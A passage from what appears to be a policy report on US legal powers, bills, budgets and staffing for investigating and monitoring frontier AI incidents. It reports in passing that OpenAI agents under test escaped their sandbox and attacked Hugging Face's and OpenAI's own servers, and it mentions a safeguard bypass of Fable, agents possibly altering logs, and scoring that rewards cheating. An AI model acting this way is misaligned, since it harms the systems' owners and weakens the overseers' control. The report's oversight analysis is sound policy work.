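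The Act also needs regular renewal. In December 2025 Congress extended it until 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A clause in section 705 preserves the information power for two years after the Act ends, which could support a single inquiry but is a poor basis for a permanent programme.

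### How an export letter switched off two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary review of new models and said it was not requiring licenses, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

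The order relied on export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two grounds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in his letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

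Commerce often uses private letters of this kind to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

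The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no code or technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's legal theory plausible overall, but strongest for a model's weights and doubtful for remote use. He points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

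Commerce could answer that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with reverse engineering. Engineers can, with much work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes finished programs. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for a model.

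No court settled the question. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had sued, then dropped its case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports.

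The White House and Anthropic never agreed on the facts. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that the government presented its evidence verbally and settled the matter through private letters, so outsiders don't know what triggers a shutdown or what ends one. It warns that companies may share less about vulnerabilities if doing so leads to recalls.

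Export law lets the Commerce Department issue subpoenas and conduct inspections to enforce its controls. These powers would help an investigator if stolen weights had gone abroad, but not if an American company's AI agents had attacked an American website. Almost every frontier developer employs foreign researchers, so Commerce could in theory make licences for their work depend on outside monitoring, but that would be an indirect and easily challenged way to regulate training.

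The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, is an even worse fit. The president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the law exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's output. The law is more useful against foreign customers of American data centres. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using it to make cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models that could aid cyberattacks.

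### Hacking laws, cyber reports and contracts

The FBI can investigate a break-in under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors can subpoena records and testimony through a grand jury, and a judge can issue a search warrant if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A break-in can justify a warrant before anyone knows whether a person intended it. But the case may end if nobody did, and grand jury secrecy limits what prosecutors can publish. Live interception requires a wiretap order, which lasts up to 30 days and needs probable cause that someone is committing a crime, so it cannot serve as routine safety monitoring.

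A 2022 law on cyber incident reporting is closer to what an investigator needs. It requires companies in critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and to preserve relevant data. If a company doesn't report and ignores CISA's questions, the agency can subpoena it. Litigants cannot use the report as evidence, and regulators cannot base enforcement on information they learned only from it. But these requirements begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline to issue it.

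More importantly, this law requires reports from victims. Hugging Face might have had to report the July attack, but OpenAI would not have had to report that its agents carried it out. If OpenAI counted as critical infrastructure, it might have had to report the 19 July compromise of its own servers.

The government can require more through procurement, because it may set terms for what it buys. Many defence contractors already have to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, keep images of affected systems for 90 days and let the defence department carry out a forensic analysis. Similar clauses in AI contracts could require developers to keep agents' transcripts or give evaluators access. But a developer can refuse to sell to the government, and the Supreme Court has held that the government may not use funding to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme.

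The government's dispute with Anthropic shows how purchasing power can be used to punish a company. In February and March 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. A federal appeals court declined to pause the label, weighing one company's financial harm against the military's choice of AI during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for these actions "slim". Published terms that apply to every bidder would be easier to defend.

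| Existing power | What it could compel after an incident | What it could do during a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Records, testimony and inspections, if they serve national defence | Require periodic reports, but not stop a run |
| Export controls | Records about exports or foreign access | Restrict foreign employees' access to weights |
| Emergency economic powers | Records of foreign transactions | Possibly require reports on foreign customers' runs |
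| Computer crime law | Evidence and testimony for a criminal case | Intercept data only if a judge finds probable cause |
| Cyber incident reporting law | A report from the victim, backed by subpoena | Nothing |
| Procurement terms | Whatever the contract provides | Whatever the contract provides |

### Subpoenas and searches

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches also protects businesses, but it allows subpoenas. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to demand records if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague and the records are reasonably relevant. A subpoena for the transcripts and staff messages related to the Hugging Face attack should easily meet that test. OpenAI could ask a judge to narrow the subpoena before facing a penalty.

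In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule because it lacked that chance to object. The rule required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, with no opportunity for a neutral review first, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail.

Closely regulated industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless search of a junkyard that dismantled cars. A warrantless inspection of such a business must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit when, where and what officials may inspect. In *Patel*, the majority said the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards.

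Frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation, so a court might require a warrant or prior review for unannounced visits. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court said that a new industry with enormous safety risks need not be exempt from inspection just because its regulation is recent, and gave nuclear power as an example. That argument would be stronger if Congress set detailed safety rules for developers as well as sending inspectors.

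A continuous data feed is harder to defend because it collects information without any particular suspicion and never stops. Lower courts have reached different results in similar cases:

- In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld electronic devices that record truckers' driving hours, because trucking is closely regulated.
- In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required home-rental websites to hand over data on nearly all their listings every month.
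- In 2023 another appeals court struck down a rule that made charter fishing boats carry satellite trackers at all times. It found that Congress had not authorised the rule and that the tracking raised serious Fourth Amendment concerns.

A feed limited to security alerts and test results from the largest runs would be more like the truckers' logs, while a copy of every transcript would be more like the rental data. The statute should also let developers challenge a demand for a new category of data before they have to supply it, except in an emergency.

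### Compelled speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. A subpoena or real-time feed would collect a company's existing logs, which are records rather than opinions. A requirement to write an assessment of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe would be easier to challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the law compelled them to take positions on contested subjects. A company could also challenge an order not to release a model on free speech grounds, since an appeals court has held that the First Amendment protects source code.

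Trade secrets are a bigger concern. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that they can be property, so the Fifth Amendment may require the government to pay compensation if it takes them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get pesticides approved. The company could have a claim if the agency disclosed data submitted while the law promised confidentiality. It had no claim for data submitted after a 1978 law explained how the agency might use and disclose them, because Monsanto knew the terms and could have chosen not to apply.

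An investigator that holds a few transcripts and keeps trade secrets out of its report should have little trouble under *Monsanto*. A real-time feed from training runs would give the government far more secrets, so clear rules on use, storage and deletion would matter more. Developers could also argue that they have less choice than Monsanto did. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property in return, and a developer could say the same about training a model.

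Requiring a developer to host embedded evaluators could also count as taking its property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California took farmers' property when it let union organisers enter their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It added that ordinary government health and safety inspections generally do not count as takings. A law that sent government inspectors into a developer would therefore be legally safer than one that forced the developer to admit a private group such as METR, unless the developer chose the evaluator or accepted access in exchange for a licence.

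### Old statutes after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when it told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court had already ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance.

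These cases weaken both attempts to apply old law to AI. A judge would not have to defer to Commerce on whether sending a prompt to Fable 5 is an export, or whether safety tests are part of an industrial study. The government would still have some advantage, because judges often hesitate to second-guess it on national security, as the appeals court did over Anthropic's supply chain label.

A subpoena after an incident is much easier to defend legally than a continuous data feed, because it concerns a specific event, a judge can review it, and Congress has given the NTSB and other agencies the same power for decades. Section 705 might even support one inquiry into an attack by a model the military uses, but it probably would not support a national monitoring system. Congress could still authorise such a system and let an agency update the thresholds and data requirements, since *Loper Bright*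 allows Congress to delegate decisions to agencies expressly.

### Three bills, compared

At least three bills in Congress would grant some of the missing authority. None has become law as of early December 2026, and any that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

The most detailed bill is H.R. 9925, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four cosponsors on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

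Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill switch bill on the same day, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill earlier, in September 2025, and pressed Senate leaders for a vote a year later, Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A draft from Senator Blackburn's office includes a title with the same main headings.

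| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce, with a new under secretary for AI security | CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security | Energy Department |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $100 million in computing, from companies earning at least $500 million from the technology | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days | None |
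| Evidence for the government | Reports, and private assessors' supporting material | Documents and testimony by subpoena | Code, training data, weights and design details |
| View of training | A licensed private assessor | None | A plan for monitoring computing |
| Power to stop | Training, release or internal use, for an imminent catastrophic risk | A model in use, after an incident | Release, if the developer refuses to take part |

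The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the new under secretary, to assess them. The assessor would get timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including for models in internal use. It would report to the government at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held.

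The bill would give embedded evaluators a legal basis. It provides for "ongoing monitoring", so the under secretary's rules might require assessors to see alerts as they arrive. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident and obtain the supporting evidence. But the government could not question OpenAI's staff under oath or demand their messages directly. A developer below the top tier would also have no such assessor.

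The bill's reporting duty is stronger than California's because it covers any "loss of control" of a model, regardless of harm. It would probably cover the Hugging Face attack. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that a brief escape from a sandbox doesn't qualify.

The emergency power has a much higher threshold. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if there were an imminent risk of harm on the scale in California's law (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The secretary could hardly have found that OpenAI's agents posed such a risk on the evidence available in late June.

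A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 more to decide. Courts could hear constitutional claims immediately but other challenges only after a final order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Leaving the 50,000-chip cluster idle for 45 days would cost $162 million, at $150,000 an hour. Violating an order could cost the developer $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

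This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is meant to prevent another shutdown without set standards, like the one in June. Officials could try to avoid the clause by giving another reason for a restriction, such as the risk of foreign spies using the model.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give CISA more of an investigator's powers. After an incident, CISA could issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and investigate abroad where the law allows. If it ordered a shutdown, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. CISA would then check compliance through an audit or on-site inspection.

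But the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It excludes incidents during adversarial exercises or "other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached a real company's servers. The bill also focuses on technology that a company offers to others, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. These limits would leave out many of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026.

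CISA would also investigate, order shutdowns and impose fines of up to $20 million a day, and companies could be less candid with an investigator that can punish them. The fines could be challenged under *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must go before a jury to win penalties for fraud. Courts might treat a new safety law differently, but the FRONTIER Act avoids most of the risk by requiring the attorney general to sue for penalties.

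**Mandatory testing.** The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme and give the Energy Department code, training data or weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day. However, a model would not have to pass any test, so a developer that cooperated could release one that performed badly.

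With the weights, the department could rerun a model's behaviour, which the METR team could not do at OpenAI. But the bill doesn't create incident investigations or specify how the department should protect the secrets it collects, which would expose the government to claims under *Monsanto*. For real-time monitoring, the bill mainly requires the department to propose, within 360 days, ways to monitor AI hardware and computing automatically and continuously. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

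### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the override would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still apply general laws, such as those on consumer protection, so the attorneys general investigating OpenAI would keep most of their powers. They could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

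A single national rule would spare developers from filing several reports on the same event, and this one would be stricter than California's for incidents without casualties. But it would also stop states from requiring more. In 2026 states had incident reporting laws, while Congress had not passed one, which is a good reason to let states keep that freedom until a federal system works.

The ban on state rules also has no delayed start, but the under secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting system, and most other federal duties would begin after a year. Developers could face no specific duty to report for about six months. The bill also doesn't specify what happens to the ban if a court strikes down the federal duties. Congress could fix both problems by letting each state rule stand until its federal replacement is in force.

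### Powers that would still be missing

The president could fill a few gaps with an executive order that publishes the standard for an emergency shutdown, puts reporting terms into federal contracts and tells agencies to share evidence. But an order alone cannot give the Super Intelligence Force subpoena power over private companies, because a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution. The Supreme Court held this in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), which stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills.

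Even if all three bills passed, nobody would have a duty to investigate a serious incident and publish its causes. The bills don't require developers to keep agents' transcripts before anyone suspects a problem, so a company that took months to notice an attack could already have deleted the evidence. They also don't give one investigator priority over other agencies, keep incident reports out of lawsuits, or protect employees from retaliation for reporting an incident.

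Congress could borrow most of this from existing law. The 2002 Act on building collapses has the investigative powers, and the 2022 cyber law protects reports. Congress would mainly have to add a trigger that covers tests and internal use, a minimum period for keeping transcripts, and permission to rerun a dangerous model under supervision.

Congress would have to write more of the law for real-time monitoring from scratch. None of the bills gives a government observer a live view of a training run, or lets an official order a short pause when the likely harm is serious but not catastrophic. Congress could require a licence for large training runs, as it does for nuclear reactors, and make monitoring a condition of the licence. This would give monitoring its strongest legal basis, but it would also let the government decide who may train a frontier model. Or Congress could give the government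 a narrower right to see alerts and test results, with a judge to settle disputes. That would intrude less, but the courts have not yet ruled on anything quite like it.

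## Staff, pay and budget

An agency can make little use of its legal powers if it cannot hire people to exercise them. Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI, the federal office with the most relevant expertise, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Staff have left, and the centre has stopped publishing its assessments of models.

Three heads of the centre left in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days because of his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. He was still doing both jobs in November.

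### What comparable bodies spend

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's total funds this year at about $15 million rather than $10 million, because the centre is also spending half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's AISI still has almost six times that much money and more than three times the staff.

The difference may already affect results. The safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found, although the centre may have reported some privately. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, so the centre seems to be short of staff rather than talent. But Paul Christiano, the best-known expert Transformer names, has since left.

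AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. That £40 million is the closest guide to what the investigator proposed in the United States would cost, though it may have to cover several years.

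Two American accident investigators show how much work different budgets support. The Chemical Safety Board's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) says that the board published 22 investigation reports in three years. Its budget was $14.4 million a year, so each report cost roughly $2 million. It did this with two or three of its five board seats filled for much of the last year, but some of the cases had been open since 2016. The NTSB has ten times the budget and takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, most of them far smaller than the Hugging Face attack.

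The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites without regulating them, is a closer comparison for monitoring. The White House requested $45 million and 120 staff for the board in fiscal year 2027, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

| Body | Main job | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Testing AI models | $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | Under a third of AISI's |
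| AISI (UK) | Testing AI models and safety research | £66 million (roughly $85 million) | More than 100 technical staff |
| Chemical Safety Board | Investigating chemical accidents | $14.4 million in 2025 | 42 |
| NTSB | Investigating transport accidents | $145 million requested for 2027, excluding an office move | 416 in September 2025 |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Overseeing safety at weapons sites | $45 million requested for 2027 | 120 requested |

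A budget doesn't guarantee staff. During the federal hiring freeze of 2025, the Chemical Safety Board could not fill vacancies for technical specialists and supervisors. The NTSB shrank from 445 employees to 416, despite some exemptions from the freeze. A monitoring team would feel staff losses sooner, since losing two specialists could leave the night shift at a developer unstaffed. Congress could exempt such posts from hiring freezes in the statute that creates them.

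### A team that grows and a post that never closes

An AI incident investigator would need digital forensics experts to recover logs and check whether an agent had altered them. It would also need machine learning engineers to rerun the model safely, and interviewers who understand how people in an organisation make mistakes. Lawyers would handle subpoenas and privilege claims, and editors would turn the evidence into a report that Congress can follow. The NTSB similarly employs metallurgists and human performance specialists alongside engineers.

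Few of the incident investigator's staff would have to be on duty at night. The NTSB keeps a response centre open around the clock and sends investigators when an accident happens. An AI incident investigator could work the same way, with a small permanent team that borrows specialists for large cases, such as a cryptographer or someone who knows the victim's software.

Monitors would mainly need to make quick judgments about one developer's systems. They would have to tell a practice server from a real one, notice when a scoring method rewards cheating, and know which engineer to call. Learning this probably takes months at each company, so an agency could not bring in replacements during an emergency. Monitors would also need the confidence to contradict engineers who know more than they do, but they would rarely need to prepare evidence for a public report.

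Some people could do both jobs, and an investigation would be good training for a monitor. But if the same staff did both, a major incident would pull them away from monitoring other developers just when a similar failure might be about to happen there.

### An illustrative estimate

The figures below show how the costs add up. They are not a forecast, and most of the inputs are assumptions.

Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works 40. Public holidays, leave, sickness and training take up perhaps 41 of an employee's 260 paid days a year, which raises the number to five.

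Suppose each of five developers has three such posts, one for security alerts, one for the training process and one for tests of saved copies of the model. The number of people is then

5 developers × 3 posts × 5 people = 75

At $300,000 each, 75 staff cost $22.5 million a year. That rate is modest compared with the full cost per person at two existing safety agencies. In fiscal year 2025 the NTSB spent about $235,000 per employee on pay and benefits, and about $342,000 with rent, travel, equipment and contracts included. The request for the nuclear weapons safety board comes to $375,000 per person.

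Changing the assumptions moves the total a long way:

- With a shared night desk of two posts for all five developers, and two daytime experts at each, 20 people cost $6 million.
- With three posts at eight developers, 120 people cost $36 million.
- If each of the original 75 people costs $600,000, the bill is $45 million.
- Eight developers at the higher price cost $72 million.

The shared desk is the obvious bargain, but the person awake at 2 a.m. would know each company's systems less well.

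An investigation team and computing would add about $32 million to any of these versions.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 75 people at $300,000 | $22.5 million |
| Permanent investigators | 25 people at the NTSB's $342,000 | $8.6 million |
| Borrowed experts | 15 people for four months, twice a year, at a yearly rate of $600,000 | $6 million |
| AI models to read evidence | Ten times what METR's inquiry used | $4 million |
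| Secure computing | 512 chips at $3 an hour | $13.5 million |
| Total | | About $55 million |

The number of chips comes from *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 proposal for a larger version of the American testing centre. The proposal cites an estimate that a government cluster for checking frontier models would need only 128 to 512 chips. That may be too few to rerun a swarm of 1,200 agents at its original speed.

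Security would cost more than the chips. The proposal calls for a core facility with no connection to outside networks, to guard against theft of models' weights. It estimates that the whole centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Those figures also cover research and pre-release testing, so they are broadly consistent with the estimate above.

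Congress has so far discussed smaller sums. A draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million for the centre, but a House spending rule limited a narrower bill to $20 million, Transformer reports. The $20 million would not cover even the 75 monitors.

### Federal pay against a developer's offer

Most federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with a ceiling of about $197,000 in 2026. Special scales for senior scientists and technical experts go up to about $228,000. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads the assessment of its models' most serious risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. That was one senior post, but shares in a fast-growing company can be worth much more than the salary, and the government can't offer anything similar.

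Federal budgets leave managers little room to make up the difference. The NTSB spends about 2.3% of its ordinary salary bill on bonuses, and its latest budget request assumes no pay rise in 2027. Its funding law also caps daily pay for individual outside experts at the rate for the top General Schedule grade, which is at most about $750. OpenAI's advertised salary works out at more than $2,100 per working day.

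AISI does not match what developers pay in shares, but it has recruited people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It offers early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish, a pension contribution of almost 29% of salary and research free of commercial pressure. A federal body could offer most of this. CAISI's halt in publication therefore also hurts recruitment, because researchers who cannot publish their work have one less reason to accept a lower salary.

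### Ways to hire

**Special hiring authority.** OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends the kind of hiring authority that Congress gave CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department's programme to subsidise chip factories, so that the centre can recruit quickly and pay more competitively. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using the senior technical pay scales, retention bonuses and direct hiring, which skips much of the usual competition between applicants.

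Congress could go further and let the agency set its own pay, as the main financial regulators do. A ceiling of $350,000 or $400,000 would still fall short of many developers' offers, but it would attract more candidates than one of $197,000. Later budget bills could also restrict that authority. Congress has made the Chemical Safety Board's funding conditional on having no more than three career senior executives, according to JD Supra's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*.

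**Secondments.** OpenAI also proposes temporary "tours of duty" for experienced researchers. An existing law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and qualifying nonprofits for up to two years, extendable to four. It doesn't cover employees of private companies, who would normally have to resign or serve as temporary government employees. A secondment of a year or two suits an investigation well but is less efficient for monitoring, since a monitor might leave soon after learning how the developer works.

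A contracted research centre could employ the engineers who rerun models and most of the monitors. The government already sponsors private, nonprofit centres that work for it over many years, including units of RAND and MITRE. They can pay more than the civil service and handle companies' confidential data under strict conflict-of-interest rules. NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, has experience managing such a contract because it sponsors a cybersecurity centre run by MITRE. Federal officials would still have to issue subpoenas and order halts, because the government may not hand those decisions to a contractor.

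These routes work better together. A core of permanent federal staff could make the legal decisions and keep records across cases. A research centre could supply most of the technical staff, and secondees could bring recent knowledge of how developers train models.

### Clearances and conflicts of interest

A Top Secret clearance often takes more than six months, and applicants normally have to be American citizens, which many leading AI researchers are not. If every monitor needed a clearance, the agency would lose some of its best candidates and might wait most of a year for the rest.

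Most of the work doesn't require a security clearance, because agents' transcripts and sandbox logs are commercial secrets rather than classified information. METR's staff have studied such material at OpenAI and Anthropic. A few people on each team would need clearances for tasks such as testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons or seeing intelligence about an attempt to steal its weights. Everyone with access to weights should still pass a background check, since a dishonest employee could do great harm without seeing a classified document.

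Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because most people who understand frontier training learned it at a developer. A federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. An engineer who owns shares in Anthropic could not investigate Anthropic, and might have to stay out of a case against OpenAI if the outcome could change the value of those shares. Officials who have to sell their shares can often postpone the tax on their gains, but shares in a private company may be hard to sell.

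Ethics rules also generally keep new officials away from matters involving a former employer for a year. The agency could manage this by assigning staff carefully. With only five developers, it could still assign a former OpenAI engineer to the other four. The removal of Burns shows the drawback of leaving such questions to politics. A rule requiring him to sell any shares and step aside from Anthropic's cases would have dealt with any conflict of interest and let the centre keep its director.

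The agency would also need rules for staff who leave. Former federal officials may not represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled, but they may often take a job at that company. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule and may not work for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the government. The same rule would suit AI monitors, but it could deter recruits who expect to return to industry.

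The agency could pay departing monitors during that year. If a quarter of the 75 monitors left annually, paying each of them $200,000 would cost about $3.8 million a year. Some taxpayers would resent it, but that is a small amount to spend to make sure that monitors aren't negotiating for jobs with the companies whose alerts they are reading.

### Fees on developers

Developers could pay for this themselves. If five of them split the $55 million equally, each would pay $11 million, about what it costs to leave a 50,000-chip cluster idle for three days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and drug makers have paid fees to help fund reviews of new medicines since 1992.

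The drug fees let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and its decisions became faster. But the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry each time Congress renews the fees, and critics say this makes it too concerned with speed. Industry pressure would be worse in AI because so few companies would pay the fees. If one of five companies paying equal fees merged with a rival or threatened to stop training in the United States, a fifth of the budget would be at stake.

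A formula in the statute would reduce this leverage. Congress could base the fee on the computation a developer uses and exempt companies below the monitoring threshold, so that the agency would have nothing to negotiate. It could also let the agency spend the money without an annual vote, as one of the main bank regulators does. Otherwise the fees would give little protection in a year when the White House or Congress wanted to cut the agency. The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* proposes no funding for the board. A House subcommittee approved $8.2 million, down from $14 million, according to Safety+Health.

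The case for fees is stronger for monitoring than for investigation. Monitoring costs rise with the number and size of training runs, so it is fair to charge the companies that carry them out. An investigator's costs depend on what goes wrong, and the public may distrust an investigation partly funded by the company under investigation. General taxation could pay for the investigator's permanent team and a reserve fund for large cases, with unspent money carried over each year. The Chemical Safety Board has such a fund, but it held only about $844,000 in September 2025.

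### Could a small agency keep up?

OpenAI's June proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before release. If the evaluators missed their deadline because they lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the centre had the capacity to evaluate their models.

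Suppose the centre has 12 evaluators and each model takes four of them a month. They can test 36 models a year, but only three at a time. If five developers each submit a model in the same month and the deadline is 30 days, two models will be released untested. A developer could also choose a busy month on purpose.

Congress could reverse the default and bar a model's release until the evaluators finish. Developers would then have a strong reason to support a larger budget for the agency. But an understaffed agency could delay a harmless model for months, and an administration could underfund the agency to keep a company it disliked off the market. A short extension for models that show specific warning signs would give evaluators more time with those models while limiting the delay.

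The institute's argument applies less to duties that don't require an official to act first. A developer that must keep transcripts for a year risks a penalty if an investigator later finds them missing, even if nobody checks in the meantime. Random inspections can also deter false records. A small agency should therefore start with record-keeping and incident reports, and add round-the-clock monitoring as it hires. OpenAI recommends introducing new responsibilities gradually, with the staff and money they require. The Federation of American Scientists expected its larger centre to need at least 18 months to reach full capacity.

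The institute also questions OpenAI's preference for a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five developers. The staffing estimate supports this, since 75 monitors are fewer than the 118 people in the NTSB's aviation office. Competing private firms would each need the same scarce experts.

A common reply to worries about capacity is that AI can help a small staff do more work. It did so in METR's inquiry, though people had to catch the models' mistakes.

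How much AI helps a monitor depends on how many false alarms it removes. Suppose, as before, that software flags about 19,000 of a developer's transcripts a day. If AI reviewers correctly dismissed 99% of them, 190 would remain. At 15 minutes each, those would take about 48 hours of human work a day, within the 72 hours that three round-the-clock posts provide. If the reviewers dismissed only 95%, the remaining 950 would take almost 240 hours, more than three times what the posts provide.

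Better reviewers could cut the three posts at each developer to one. Cutting the last one would be unsafe, because someone with authority has to be awake to judge an alert and insist on a pause. One post at each of five developers still takes 25 people and costs $7.5 million a year, three-quarters of CAISSI's regular budget.

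## Whether such bodies would last

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, fired two members of the NTSB and dismissed every member of a board that reviewed major hacks. It has also told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. None of these bodies regulates an industry, so a lack of enforcement powers would not necessarily protect an AI investigator.

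### How one memo emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a Department of Homeland Security panel of federal officials and company experts, operated under an executive order that President Biden signed in 2021. According to Gizmodo, its cases included the Log4Shell software flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

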